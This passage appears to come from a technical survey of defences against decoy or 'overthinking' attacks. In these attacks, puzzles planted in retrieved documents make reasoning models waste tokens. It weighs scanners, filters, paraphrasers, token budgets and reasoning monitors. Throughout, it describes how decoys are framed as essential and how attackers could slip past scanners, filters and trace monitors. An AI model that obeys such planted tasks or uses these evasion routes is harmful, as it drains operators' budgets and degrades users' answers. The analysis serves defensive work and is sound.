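A scanner, also called a guardrail, is a classifier that checks text and either blocks it or lets it through. In the 2026 revision, Kumar and colleagues tested Llama Guard, an open model from Meta, and the commercial scanners Lakera and GA Guard on context-agnostic decoys. None flagged the decoys, so the reasoning model did as much extra work as it did without a scanner. The results don't cover context-aware decoys.

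Kumar and colleagues describe Llama Guard as a detector of prompt injection, but Meta built it to recognise unsafe content, such as help with violence or crime. A maths exercise is not unsafe, so Llama Guard classified it correctly. The other two misses are more worrying because companies buy those products to stop injections. A puzzle may have got past them because it doesn't look like a typical injection.

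A decoy is recognizable because it is out of place in the document, so a scanner has to compare it with the rest of the text or with the user's question. General-purpose models can do this to some extent, since they often flagged OverThink's decoys in tests by Zhou and colleagues.

### Scanners for irrelevant tasks

*PromptSleuth* (2025) describes a scanner of this kind. A language model lists the tasks in a text, summarises each in two to five words, and judges whether it is related to the application's intended task. In an application limited to managing email, "reply to email" is related and "disable antivirus" is not. The scanner raises an alert if it finds even one unrelated task.

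A context-aware decoy is harder to catch than one that has nothing to do with the page. "Estimate state values" would clearly be unrelated to a page about museum opening hours. But one example published by Kumar and colleagues is attached to an article about Mars landings, and it presents its calculation as a landing simulation whose output is needed for any answer. A scanner that summarizes this as "run landing simulation" might well classify it as related to a question about landing on Mars.

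*AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou et al., 2026) uses written rules instead of simply testing whether the text is related to the user's task. A monitoring model receives the task, the suspicious text, the main model's response and the rules, then gives a short explanation and a verdict. One rule exempts instructions that the task requires, so the monitor need not flag a recipe that tells the reader to preheat the oven. In one of the paper's examples, the monitor flags a request to name the world's longest river in addition to doing the main task. That request is as harmless as a Sudoku, which suggests that similar rules could catch a context-agnostic decoy.

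The table compares their system with other scanners on AgentDojo, a set of tasks for agents that use tools, and GovReport, a set of long government reports for a model to summarise.

| Scanner | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo: ordinary tasks completed | GovReport: attacks that succeeded | GovReport: summary score without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 73% | 86% | 0.31 |
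| PromptGuard | 13% | 40% | 86% | 0.31 |
| PIGuard | 6% | 71% | 80% | 0.31 |
| DataSentinel | 14% | 70% | 12% | 0.07 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7% | 73% | 23% | 0.31 |
| AgentWatcher | 1% | 71% | 6% | 0.31 |

PromptGuard and PIGuard stopped almost none of the attacks in the long reports. DataSentinel stopped most of them but ruined the summaries, presumably because it also blocked clean reports. An operator who tests a scanner on short passages could therefore get a very misleading result. These attacks were ordinary injections, and the reports went to a small model that doesn't write out its reasoning, so the percentages are weak evidence of how many decoys each scanner would catch.

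To handle long documents, AgentWatcher measures which parts of the input received the most attention while the main model wrote its response, and sends only those parts to the monitor. This is too late for a decoy, because the operator has already paid for the reasoning by the time there is a response. The method might also select the wrong parts, because a successful decoy leaves only a word or so in the answer. *DriftNet* (2026), which looks for agents whose actions drift away from the user's task, has the same timing problem. If the agent solves a puzzle in its reasoning and then carries on as normal, there may be no drift to detect.

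The rules could still be useful before the reasoning model sees any retrieved passages. Wang and colleagues point out that GPT-OSS-Safeguard lets users write their own detection prompts. An operator could have it check each passage for problems that the reader has no need to solve. Splitting long documents into passages should help with length, but a split in the wrong place could separate the puzzle from the instruction to solve it.

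If decoys are rare, most of a scanner's alarms could be false. Suppose one request in a thousand contains a decoy, and a scanner catches 95% of decoys but also flags 1% of clean requests. It would raise about ten false alarms for every decoy it caught. Dropping a flagged passage and answering from the remaining sources is therefore more sensible than refusing the request.

### Predicting the length of the reasoning

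A company that runs an open-weight model can look for warning signs in the model's internal activity. In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a linear predictor to estimate how many reasoning tokens a model would write, using its internal activity just before the first one. On mathematics questions, the predicted and actual counts had correlations above 0.8 for a range of models.

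They suggest using the predictor to detect overthinking before it begins, and they test this in an appendix on 100 questions altered with the OverThink attack. A high prediction may only mean that the user asked a hard question, so an operator could compare the predictions with and without the retrieved text, and inspect the text if it accounts for most of the expected reasoning. Customers of commercial models can't do this because they have no access to the models' internal activity.

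### Filtering with a second model

A filter reads the user's question and the retrieved text, and passes the model only the parts that seem relevant. This looked like an excellent defence in February 2025, when it cut o1's reasoning on FreshQA to between 0.5 and 0.9 times the normal amount under every attack, with no loss of accuracy. Reasoning probably fell below normal because o1 had less text to work through.

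The unchanged accuracy is limited evidence that filtering preserves the information a model needs. The researchers chose questions whose answers rarely change, and o1 may have already known many of those answers. It could therefore have answered correctly even if a filter had deleted the relevant paragraph.

The 2026 revision tested filtering on MuSR's invented stories, with GPT-4o as the filter. The table also includes the results for paraphrasing.

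| Text given to the reasoning model | Input tokens | Reasoning tokens | Accuracy | Contextual correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean story | 1,174 | 544 | 60% | 100% |
| Context-agnostic decoy, no defence | 1,520 | 3,710 | 100% | 100% |
| Context-agnostic decoy, filtered | 378 | 3,034 | 0% | 0% |
| Context-aware decoy, filtered | 418 | 454 | 30% | 100% |
| Context-agnostic decoy, paraphrased | 348 | 250 | 50% | 100% |
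| Context-aware decoy, paraphrased | 668 | 820 | 40% | 100% |

With the context-agnostic decoy, filtering left reasoning at almost six times its normal level and reduced accuracy to zero, apparently because the filter kept the decoy and removed the story. The decoy had added about 346 tokens to the story, and the filter's output and the question together came to only 378.

The filter was instructed to keep whatever was "highly relevant to answering the user's query". Nothing in a murder mystery states who the murderer is, and the clues are scattered through the story, with few that look important alone. The decoy, however, is explicitly described as important, in wording such as "This challenge is crucial to solve the user question", an example Kumar and colleagues give. A filter that accepts this description will keep the puzzle. On FreshQA, by contrast, the page often contains a sentence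 that answers the question directly, so the filter has something better to choose.

The reasoning model then received the puzzle without the story, and all its answers were about the puzzle. Users would notice this immediately, so the attack was no longer stealthy. But the operator was still worse off than with no filter, because each request cost nearly as much and the answer was useless.

Filtering removed the extra reasoning caused by context-aware decoys, bringing reasoning down to 0.8 times the clean level. Accuracy also fell. Kumar and colleagues give it as 30% in the table and 40% in the accompanying text, where they also say it dropped by roughly half, which fits 30% better. They explain that context-aware decoys are so closely tied to the document that removing them also removes useful information. That may be true, but they don't report what the filter does to a clean story. If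 it deletes scattered clues there as well, the loss of accuracy has little to do with the decoy.

Operators who want to use a filter should run it on clean documents first. They could also ask it to identify passages to delete rather than passages to keep, and treat the removal of most of a document as an error. The filter should be a model that doesn't reason at length, like GPT-4o. Otherwise an attacker could make the filter solve the decoy task too.

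### Paraphrasing

Paraphrasing the retrieved text is a reasonable defense against attacks that depend on exact strings of characters, but a decoy task depends on its meaning, which a faithful paraphrase preserves. A paraphrased Markov decision process has the same states and rewards as the original, and the instruction to solve it can survive too.

The February 2025 results fit this explanation for context-agnostic decoys, which still multiplied reasoning by 9.9 and 11.5 after paraphrasing. With context-aware decoys, reasoning fell to 0.7 and 0.6 times the clean level. Their effect may depend more on the precise claim that connects the puzzle to the subject, which a paraphraser can easily make vague.

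In the 2026 revision, the order reversed. The context-agnostic decoy fell to 0.5 times the clean level, while the context-aware one remained at 1.5 times. A paraphrase of the altered story should have been about as long as the original, around 1,500 tokens, but the paraphrased input with the context-agnostic decoy was only 348 tokens. The paraphraser must have summarised the text or left out large parts of it, in effect filtering it, even though its prompt told it to retain all important information.

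The revision describes the 1.5-fold result as a substantial increase. It amounts to 276 tokens, and there is no figure for the same context-aware decoy without a defence. On FreshQA, handwritten context-aware decoys increased o1's reasoning only 2.3-fold even without a defence. Paraphrasing may therefore have removed either much of the effect on MuSR or very little of it.

### What the small samples can support

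The clean row in the MuSR table is odd and may come from a different model or setting than the attack row. Accuracy was 60% on clean stories and 100% when a decoy was present, and there is no obvious reason why a puzzle about states and rewards would help a model solve a murder mystery. Answers averaged 648 tokens on clean stories but 30 under attack. The figure of 3,710 reasoning tokens matches o4-mini's average on the murder mysteries in the revision's largest test, where o4-mini scored 58% under attack.

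All the accuracy figures are multiples of 10%, so each row probably has ten answers. If so, the rise from six correct answers to ten would happen by chance about 9% of the time. A fall from six to three, as with the filtered context-aware decoys, would happen by chance more than a third of the time. A fall from six to zero would happen by chance only about 1% of the time, so the filter's failure on context-agnostic decoys is probably real.

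The clean input is about as long as MuSR's murder mysteries, and the published example of these has two suspects. If the others do too, random guessing would be right half the time, so scores of 30%, 40% and 50% are all compatible with guessing. A score of 0% means that the model wasn't naming a suspect at all.

The two versions of the paper don't establish which kind of decoy survives paraphrasing, because their experiments used different questions and too few of them. They show that a context-agnostic decoy can get through a paraphraser and, separately, through a filter. Either failure is large enough that an operator should test each defence on the application's own documents before relying on it.

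### The cost of checking every request

An input defence costs money on every request but saves money only when a decoy is present. If the defence costs f per request and a decoy adds D to the cost of a share h of requests, the defence pays for itself only if:

f < hD

Paraphrasing long documents fails this test. The average FreshQA request contains about 7,300 input tokens, nearly all from the document. Rewriting them with GPT-6 Sol, at its output price of $10 per million tokens, would cost about 7.3 cents. If a decoy made GPT-6 Astra write 6,600 extra reasoning tokens, as happened with o1, each affected request would cost another 33 cents. Paraphrasing would save money only if more than 22% of requests contained a decoy.

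Rewriting the document would also be slow. At 100 tokens per second, it would take 73 seconds, while the decoy would delay the answer by 66 seconds. Every user would have to wait for the rewrite, including those whose documents contain no decoy.

A scanner is much cheaper because it writes only a short verdict. A filter writes out what it keeps, but even when there is no attack, it can save money by giving the expensive model less to read. Cutting a request from 7,300 input tokens to 1,000 would have saved about 9 cents with o1 at its 2025 price. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many useful passages the filter deletes.

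Scanning and paraphrasing can happen before a user asks a question. An operator with a fixed collection can process each document once, when someone adds or edits it, and reuse the result for every later request. This works less well for live web pages, although the operator can still reuse the result until the page changes. A filter has to run again for each new question because it uses the question to decide what to keep.

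### Retrieving only the relevant passages

Kumar and colleagues suggest another way to filter: divide documents into passages and retrieve only those closest in meaning to the question. Many applications already do this. They convert the question and each passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, compare the lists, and give the model the few passages most similar to the question.

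Passage selection should work fairly well against a context-agnostic decoy that stands alone, because a list of states and rewards has little in common with a question about a museum. It will work less well if the decoy shares a passage with the museum's opening hours. It offers no protection on short pages if the application treats each page as a single passage. Kumar and colleagues tested only filtering with a language model, so they did not measure how many of their decoys passage selection would remove.

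An attacker can also write text to match the question. Zhang and colleagues planted passages containing contradictions rather than decoy tasks. They kept the target question's names and phrasing in these passages, and the retrieval system selected the planted passage every time. A context-aware decoy about a Mars landing simulation could presumably exploit the same weakness.

They then added a filter modelled on TrustRAG, which scores retrieved passages for trustworthiness before the model reads them. The table shows the amplification factors.

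| Model | No defence | With the trust filter |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.79× | 5.30× |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6.92× | 3.97× |
| Qwen-Plus | 24.72× | 3.95× |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.41× | 8.42× |
| GPT-5.1 | 7.55× | 4.09× |

The filter removed about 88% of the extra reasoning for Qwen-Plus but only 21% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Zhang and colleagues report that most of the planted passages still got through. Decoy tasks may be easier for a trust filter to detect than contradictions, since a puzzle is more obviously out of place, but this test can't show that.

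### Caching answers and known decoys

Caching means storing a result so that the application can reuse it. If a hundred people ask when the same museum opens, the model can reason about the page once, and the application can give everyone the stored answer. If the page contains a decoy, the operator then pays for one long reasoning trace instead of a hundred.

The saving applies to clean requests too. If stored answers cover a share c of all requests, and attacked requests are no more or less likely to be among them, the cost of reasoning becomes:

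(1 − c)NRp[1 + h(A − 1)]

The total bill is smaller, but the decoy still increases it by the same percentage. Caching gives extra protection only where the attacked pages attract many repeated questions. Pages that attract such questions are also the ones an attacker would most like to alter.

Exact matching misses questions that differ by a single word. Matching by meaning finds more of them but may return an answer to a slightly different question. A stored answer can also contain the decoy's planted word or a mistake the decoy caused. The application will keep returning that answer until the operator deletes it, even if the source page has been cleaned up.

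Liu and colleagues propose that providers keep a database of prompts that have led to very long reasoning and compare new prompts with them. For known attacks, the provider could return a prepared response and skip the reasoning. The researchers expect this to work best against attackers who repeatedly use similar prompts.

A context-agnostic decoy fits that description because the attacker can paste one template into thousands of pages. The comparison would have to work on passages rather than complete prompts, since the question and the surrounding document vary between requests. It should also look for similar text rather than exact copies, or the attacker could avoid it by changing a few rewards in the puzzle. Context-aware decoys share less wording, and a new kind of decoy will succeed at least once before it enters the database.

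### Marking untrusted text

Developers can also leave the outside text as it is and tell the model not to trust it. *RAISED* (2026), whose main subject is training models to resist injections, describes two common ways to do this:

- With spotlighting, the application puts markers such as « and » around everything a tool returns. The developer's instructions tell the model not to follow any instructions between them.
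- With sandwiching, the application repeats the user's task after each tool response.

Neither requires a second model or any training. Sandwiching lengthens the input, because an agent that calls 30 tools receives its task 30 more times. *Reasoning Hijacking* (2026) used similar prompts, including an explicit warning about injected text, as defences against an attack on models that classify spam, toxic comments and negative reviews.

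No published work appears to test either method on decoy tasks. Sandwiching seems unlikely to help much, because a decoy doesn't try to replace the user's task, and repeating the user's question gives the model no reason to skip the decoy. One published decoy even reminds the model to answer the user's question.

Spotlighting applies more directly to a context-agnostic decoy, which is an instruction inside the marked text, than to a context-aware decoy, which the model can solve without obeying any instruction. Ye and colleagues also found that models largely disregard role labels, which is another reason to be cautious about spotlighting, although an explicit rule about markers may work better than a label alone.

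Some applications can't use such a rule everywhere. Marking a skill file as text to ignore, for example, would defeat its purpose.

An operator could easily test this by running the same decoys with no markers, with spotlighting and with sandwiching, and comparing the token counts. The test should include clean documents, because the warning itself might make the model spend more time considering whether the text is safe.

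### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

A stricter approach uses two models. A trusted planner sees the user's request and decides what to do, but never reads outside text. A second model reads that text and returns only specific values in a fixed format. For the museum question, the planner would request a Sunday opening time, and the second model would have to return a time of day, so a stray "true" would not fit the format.

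*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) tests this kind of separation against injections that try to change an agent's actions or the values it uses. In 42 of its tasks, the agent can do what the user asked, such as upvoting a post, without reading the injected text. In another 78, the injection supplies a false value, such as a link to a malicious copy of a software project, in the format that the planner expects, so requiring a fixed format doesn't filter it out.

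In this design, the planner would never see a decoy task, so its reasoning should stay the same length. The reader would see it and could solve it before returning a valid opening time. Checking the format or the agent's actions would not reveal the extra work. Wang and colleagues similarly point out that defences restricting where data can go can't stop an attack that leaves the flow of data unchanged.

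The operator can reduce this risk by choosing a reader that doesn't write out its reasoning. In tests by Liu and colleagues, two ordinary language models wrote at most about 100 tokens in response to OverThink's prompts. Such a reader is enough for looking up an opening time, but may not be for a murder mystery, a contract or an unfamiliar code repository, where the user needs a reasoning model to study the untrusted text itself.

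## Capping and monitoring the model's reasoning

When a reasoning model has to read untrusted text itself, an operator can still limit how much it writes and monitor for requests that run unusually long. The limit caps the cost of each request, and monitoring helps the operator find the documents responsible, but neither measure keeps the decoy away from the model.

### Controls available today

Among the usual settings, only an output limit sets a firm maximum. OpenAI calls it `max_output_tokens` in one interface and `max_completion_tokens` in another. The limit includes reasoning tokens, so it doesn't reserve any tokens for the answer, as a developer points out in *Limiting maximum number of reasoning tokens*, a thread on OpenAI's forum.

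The reasoning effort setting is only guidance. OpenAI lists seven values for it: none, minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh and max. Most of these are relative terms, and OpenAI notes that some models support only a few of them. Vercel, whose gateway passes requests to many providers, warns that an effort level does not correspond to a fixed percentage of the output. The gateway may also change max to xhigh when a request can go to more than one provider.

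Some models let developers turn reasoning off. Together AI, which hosts open-weight models, distinguishes between models that always reason, models whose reasoning can be switched on or off, and models with adjustable reasoning effort. Turning reasoning off is probably the strongest of these controls for simple lookups, since ordinary language models barely responded to OverThink's prompts in Liu and colleagues' tests. It offers less protection in a coding agent, which can still write a script to solve the decoy.

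OpenAI recommends the top of its reasoning effort range only when a developer's own tests show a clear benefit. The common uses it lists include code review and deeper research. Both can involve reading a lot of outside text, so the applications most exposed to decoys may also run at the highest effort.

Settings can interact in unexpected ways. In *Gpt-5.4 ignores reasoning_effort="none" when max_completion_tokens is used*, a forum user reports that adding an output limit made the model reason even though the request had turned reasoning off. The reasoning used up the limit, and the response came back empty. This is a single report, and OpenAI may have fixed the problem since, but it is a good reason to test the exact combination of settings an application uses.

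### What lower effort does to a decoy

Kumar and colleagues tested a context-agnostic decoy on o1 at three reasoning effort levels. The figures come from the February 2025 version of the paper, which used five FreshQA questions for this test. The 2026 revision gives the same figures, rounded.

| Effort | Clean reasoning tokens | Under attack | Tokens added | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 345 ± 248 | 4,940 ± 686 | 4,595 | 14.3× |
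| Medium (default) | 751 ± 410 | 7,313 ± 347 | 6,562 | 9.7× |
| High | 806 ± 354 | 10,176 ± 1,003 | 9,370 | 12.6× |

At low effort, o1 under attack used about half as many tokens as at high effort and about a third fewer than at medium effort. The amplification factor did not fall, because lower effort shortened o1's reasoning without the attack by a larger proportion.

Lowering the reasoning effort mainly saves money on ordinary traffic. If 1% of requests contained this decoy, moving from medium to low effort would cut the average reasoning per request by about half, from 817 tokens to 391. Of the 426 tokens saved, about 402 would come from clean requests and only 24 from attacked ones. The share of reasoning wasted on decoys would rise from 8% to 12%.

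Kumar and colleagues don't report accuracy at each level, so the test doesn't show what the savings cost in quality.

### Choosing an output limit

Gu and colleagues' survey of latency attacks ranks ways of controlling reasoning by how much they guarantee, and only hard limits guarantee a ceiling. A limit also works without recognising the attack, so an attacker can't get past it by disguising the decoy, as they might with detection. The survey cites ReasoningBomb's results, in which more than 98% of the attack prompts got past each of three detection methods.

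A token limit harms legitimate requests that need more tokens than it allows. Suppose that in a research assistant's logs, clean requests use 1,000 output tokens on average, with 95% below 3,000, 99% below 6,000 and 99.9% below 15,000. Suppose also that one request in a thousand contains a decoy that adds 6,600 tokens, as in the larger o1 tests, so an attacked request uses about 7,600. The table shows the effect of three limits on 100,000 requests at GPT-6 Astra's output price.

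| Output limit | Clean requests cut off | Attacked requests cut off | Saved on attacked requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | about 5,000 | 100 | $23 |
| 6,000 | about 1,000 | 100 | $8 |
| 15,000 | about 100 | 0 | $0 |

A limit of 6,000 would fit 99% of clean requests, but it would cut off about 1,000 legitimate questions to save $8 on decoys. The questions it cut off would tend to be the hardest, and the operator would still pay about $300 for their unfinished responses, many of them empty. The 100 attacked requests would also fail, though most would have produced a good answer without the limit.

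The 15,000 limit would not affect this decoy, but it would reduce the cost of decoys that cause longer reasoning. Optimised decoys made o1 write an average of 13,555 reasoning tokens in the February 2025 tests, and MiniMax-M2 averaged almost 29,000 in Liu and colleagues' tests. For an application with such varied requests, a limit is best used as a safeguard against extreme cases.

Limits work much better when normal requests need similar amounts of reasoning, as they do on SQuAD. With o1, a limit of 1,000 reasoning tokens would leave plenty of room for most clean questions and would stop an attacked request after about 6 cents of output, instead of 45 cents, at o1's 2025 price.

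The user would still need an answer, so the application should retry without the retrieved page or use other sources. Let B be the limit, q the share of clean requests that hit it, D the number of tokens the decoy adds and h the share of requests that contain one. An unnecessary retry wastes B tokens, while stopping a decoy saves D − B. The arrangement saves money if:

qB < h(D − B)

If one clean SQuAD question in a thousand hit the 1,000-token limit, and one request in a thousand contained a decoy, retries would waste an average of 1 token per request and save about 6. For the research assistant with a 6,000-token limit, retries would waste 60 tokens per request and save 0.6.

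Gu and colleagues describe a more successful use of the 99th percentile in TrackShield, a defence for software that follows objects in video. TrackShield uses the 99th percentile of normal load to limit how many objects the software tries to match between frames. On its own, this limit cut tracking time under attack from about 140 milliseconds to 13. According to the survey, a road scene has a plausible maximum number of objects, whereas an operator can't know how hard the next legitimate question will be.

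### Budgets for a whole agent run

An output limit applies to a single response, so the malicious tool built by Zhou and colleagues got around it with a chain of calls. Gu and colleagues say more generally that limits on separate stages do not limit the whole system. In another test of TrackShield, the limit held at the stage it protected, but an earlier stage took 10.85 of the 10.94 seconds spent on tracking.

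A run budget should cover input as well as output, because input accounted for most of the cost when Dong and colleagues attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro. An application can enforce a budget in dollars as follows:

1. After each call, add its cost to a running total, using the provider's usage record.
2. Before the next call, estimate what its input will cost.
3. Divide the money left by the price per output token, and use the result as the output limit for that call.
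4. If the limit is too low for the agent to do anything useful, stop the run.

Suppose a run has a budget of $1, has spent 70 cents and needs 10 cents of input for its next call. At $50 per million output tokens, the remaining 20 cents buys 4,000 output tokens. If the agent can start other agents or use tools that call a model, those calls have to draw on the same budget.

Long legitimate jobs can also exceed a run budget. When one does, the agent can pause between calls, show the user what it has done and ask whether to continue, which is much better than returning an empty response. A scheduled job may have nobody to ask, so the application needs a safe way to stop. For example, an agent that stops halfway through editing a repository may leave it broken.

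A monthly spending limit on the whole account is a useful last resort, but it doesn't distinguish attacked requests from clean ones. If all requests are blocked once the limit is reached, an attacker can take the service offline for every user by running up the bill. Separate limits for each feature would confine the damage to the feature under attack, and a warning well below the limit would give staff time to investigate.

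### Setting the budget from the question alone

A fixed limit is the same for every question. Kumar and colleagues discuss deciding in advance how much reasoning each request needs. They warn that an attacker could write a document that makes a request seem to need more reasoning than it does. They suggest, but have not tested, estimating the effort only from trusted text, such as the user's question.

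A small model could read the question without the retrieved documents and choose a token budget, which the application would then apply to the full request. The budget would be B = g(q), where q is the question, so changing a document could not change B. If the small model also read a document z, the budget would be g(q, z), which an attacker could influence through z.

The application has to enforce the budget as a hard limit. If the estimator only chooses an effort level, a decoy can still lengthen the reasoning, just as it made o1 write 4,940 tokens at low effort.

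The method fails when the difficulty lies in the document. SQuAD and MuSR questions are similar in length, averaging 11.5 and 15.3 tokens, but they can need very different amounts of reasoning. The table shows the 2026 revision's average reasoning token counts for clean documents.

| Model | SQuAD | Murder mysteries | Team allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 160 | 1,300 | 1,180 |
| GPT-5 | 150 | 1,030 | 1,140 |
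| Gemini 2.5 | 160 | 1,180 | 2,290 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 220 | 380 | 440 |

Even a budget of five times the SQuAD average would be too small for a typical murder mystery with o1, GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5. An estimator might guess that a question about a murderer needs more thought, but the wording of a question such as "Why does this test fail?" doesn't show whether the cause is a typo or a bug that takes hours to find.

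The user's question may also contain untrusted text. For example, a user might paste an email from someone else into the chat and ask for a reply.

A simpler option is to set the budget by feature, with a small one for looking up opening hours and a large one for reviewing contracts. The operator knows which feature the user has opened, and nothing in the document can change that. Contract review is still exposed, but a decoy on a museum page can't use the budget meant for contracts.

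### From prompted budgets to built-in controls

Kumar and colleagues compare their proposal to TALE, a method Han and colleagues published in 2025. TALE estimates how difficult a problem is and writes a token budget into the prompt. According to Gu and colleagues, a related method that tells the model to be concise shortened responses by about 48%, with almost no loss of accuracy outside mathematics.

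These methods aim to save money on ordinary requests. The model may exceed a budget that appears only in its prompt, and a decoy adds a competing instruction to solve a long problem. Built-in effort settings now serve much the same purpose without a number in the prompt, but they don't guarantee a maximum either.

The survey describes two more recent approaches. CoT-Valve adjusts the model's weights to shorten its reasoning. On a set of school mathematics problems, it cut the average length from 741 tokens to 225, while accuracy fell by less than 0.2 percentage points. Conformal Thinking stops the reasoning when the model seems confident enough, or when more work seems unlikely to help, and offers a statistical guarantee under certain assumptions.

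Confidence-based stopping could help against decoys if it measured confidence in the answer to the user's question. A model may be able to give a museum's opening time as soon as it has read the page, long before it has solved the decoy puzzle. But if the obfuscation instruction leads the model to treat the puzzle's solution as necessary for the answer, its confidence may stay low. Gu and colleagues caution that methods like these still need testing against attackers who adapt to them.

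### Predicting the length before the model writes

The length predictor that Sheng and colleagues published in June 2025 is an option only for a company that runs its own model. It is a weighted sum of the model's activations h, the numbers it computes internally, at the last position of the prompt:

predicted reasoning tokens = w · h + b

They fitted the weights w and the constant b on 90% of MATH, a set of math problems at five difficulty levels, and tested the predictor on the rest. For one model, predicted and actual lengths had a correlation of 0.84, so the predictor accounted for about 70% of the variation in length.

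The researchers also subtracted the average activations for the easiest problems from the averages for harder ones, and the differences pointed in nearly the same direction at every level of difficulty. Adding a small multiple of this direction to the activations lengthened the reasoning, and subtracting it shortened the reasoning.

Subtracting it from every request would be a poor defence. On a set of difficult science questions, the strongest setting cut a 32-billion-parameter model's reasoning from 5,881 tokens to 266, but accuracy fell from 56% to 17%. The researchers could shorten reasoning on easier questions without hurting performance, so the method may suit applications that only answer simple questions.

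In the test on OverThink, which used general chatbot requests from the AlpacaEval set, the predicted lengths were clearly higher for the attacked versions. The paper shows this in a graph but gives no detection or false-alarm rate, and the researchers describe the application only as a possible direction.

This was probably an easy test, because the predictor was trained on mathematics problems and adding a puzzle to an ordinary chatbot request makes the request look much more like one. A harder test would include context-aware decoys and legitimate documents that contain calculations, such as a guide to income tax. The prediction also depends only on the prompt, so it can't show whether the model will work on the decoy in a particular run.

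### Detecting reasoning that has gone wrong

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Goes Astray*, present RADAR, a system that tries to distinguish useful reasoning from wasted reasoning while the model is still writing. It uses four categories:

- Direct answering moves steadily towards an answer.
- Effective reflection includes a few checks or corrections that help.
- Excessive reflection continues after the model already has a complete answer, and adds little.
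- Persistent looping repeats almost the same text until the model reaches its output limit.

RADAR uses attention weights, which show how strongly a model draws on each earlier token when it writes the next one. It measures how attention shifts between the prompt and the model's own output, how similar the attention patterns are for words that appear in both, and how many tokens the model has written. A simple classifier turns these three measurements into a probability for each category. The paper describes the first measurement as attention to the prompt, but the formula adds up attention to the output, so anyone reimplementing RADAR would need to check which is correct.

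Across five open-weight models, RADAR chose the correct category 89.8% of the time (reported as micro-F1, which equals accuracy here). It often gave early warning. On questions missing an essential premise, the combined probability of the two harmful categories reached 50% after about 450 tokens on average, while repetition began at about 4,450.

When RADAR detects a harmful state, it can shift the model's attention back towards a normal pattern. This reduced the average share of attacked runs that ended in a loop from 37.0% to 27.2%. The reduction ranged from 2.4 percentage points for Qwen3.6-27B to 16 points for two models derived from DeepSeek-R1. Average accuracy on ordinary tasks rose by four points. More than a quarter of the attacked runs still looped, so operators would also need an output limit.

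Zhang and colleagues did not test OverThink decoys, but their labelling rules suggest that RADAR would miss many of them. A long calculation counts as direct answering if it keeps moving forward, and up to five useful checks count as effective reflection. The rules classify how the reasoning develops without considering whether it helps the user. A model could use thousands of tokens to work methodically through a Markov decision process, and its reasoning could still fall into a normal category.

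The attention measurements might not help either. A model solving such a decoy copies rewards from the prompt and adds them up, so it probably attends to the same numbers in the prompt and in its reasoning. RADAR associates this similarity in attention with normal reasoning. In one model, the similarity score averaged 0.81 for direct answering and 0.71 for effective reflection, but 0.39 for looping and 0.12 for excessive reflection.

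Some decoys might still trigger an alarm. A puzzle with missing details resembles the missing-premise questions in RADAR's tests, and a hard Sudoku might make a model recheck its work repeatedly. An attacker who knew about RADAR could avoid both patterns by choosing a complete problem with a straightforward method.

A company with access to attention weights could adapt the idea by measuring how much attention the model gives to the user's question and to each retrieved passage. If someone asks about opening hours and the model generates 2,000 tokens while attending mainly to one forum post, that post is worth inspecting. The measure would be less useful for questions about a contract or a murder mystery, because the model should concentrate on the document.

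### Checking the trace for unrelated work

Reading the model's reasoning trace is a more direct way to find a decoy task, because the model works through the task there. Kumar and colleagues suggest checking the trace with a smaller model or simple rules, but they have not tested either approach.

A rule could search reasoning traces for words such as "Sudoku" or "Markov" when the user's question is unrelated to them. It could also search for comments that a task is strange or irrelevant, since models sometimes say this and then solve the puzzle anyway. These rules need almost no compute, but an attacker can avoid the listed words by choosing a different kind of puzzle. A language model could instead compare the work in the trace with the user's question. This check would be less reliable against a context-aware decoy, because the trace may repeat the decoy's false claim that the answer depends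 on the calculation.

A monitor saves money only if it runs while the model is still generating its reasoning. Suppose a decoy would produce a trace of 7,500 tokens and the monitor checks it every 500. Rereading the whole trace each time would mean reading 60,000 tokens over 15 checks. Reading only the newest part along with the question would reduce that to 7,500 tokens of trace, plus the question at each check. A monitor that detected the puzzle at the second check could stop the request after 1,000 tokens, and the application could try again without the suspicious page. Traces shorter than 500 tokens would need no check, which keeps the cost low for simple questions.

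Not every operator can see the trace. OpenRouter, another gateway, notes that most models return their reasoning, but some, such as OpenAI's o-series, do not. Together AI returns the reasoning in a separate field from the answer. The summaries that OpenAI and Anthropic provide may leave out a puzzle. The providers can read the full trace, but they may not know which parts of the prompt came from outside.

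Vercel lets operators exclude the reasoning from responses. Doing so does not reduce what they pay, and they lose useful evidence unless they store the trace elsewhere.

Reasoning traces only partly record how a model reaches its answer. Kumar and colleagues cite research in which pressure from prompts made traces more cryptic.

### Alerts based on token counts

An operator who can't see the trace can still set alerts on the token counts in the usage record. An alert can have a lower threshold than an output limit because it doesn't interrupt anyone. For the research assistant above, an alert at 6,000 tokens would flag all 100 attacked requests along with about 1,000 clean ones, so only about one alert in eleven would be for an attack.

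The ratio of reasoning tokens to answer tokens can help detect attacks on simple questions, but the threshold has to depend on the task. On SQuAD, o1 wrote about 5 reasoning tokens per answer token on clean passages and about 170 under attack. But GPT-5 wrote roughly 100 reasoning tokens per answer token on clean murder mysteries, because it reasoned at length and then gave a very short answer.

Grouping requests by source should work much better, because any request that retrieves an altered page may run long. This requires the application to store the identity of each retrieved passage with the token count.

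Suppose clean requests average 600 reasoning tokens with a standard deviation of 600, which is close to o1's results on FreshQA. A decoy adds 6,600 tokens but works only one time in three, so it raises the average for its page by 2,200. Over 50 requests, the average for an ordinary page would typically vary by about 600/√50, or 85 tokens, so the page with the decoy would stand out clearly. After five requests, the typical variation would be about 270 tokens, and there would be a 13% chance that the decoy had not worked yet.

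Some pages lead to long reasoning because they are difficult. The operator can allow for this by comparing the length of the model's reasoning on each page with earlier runs on the same page. A sudden increase just after someone edited the page would be strong evidence of a decoy, and running the same questions several times on the old and new versions should confirm it.

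## Training models to ignore injected tasks

Training a model on many prompts that contain planted tasks might teach it to ignore them. Output limits and alerts don't make a model less likely to work on a decoy. Only a model's developer, or a company that fine-tunes an open-weight model, can do this training. Other operators have to choose a model based on published test results, most of which concern injections more dangerous than decoys.

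### Planted problems that change the answer

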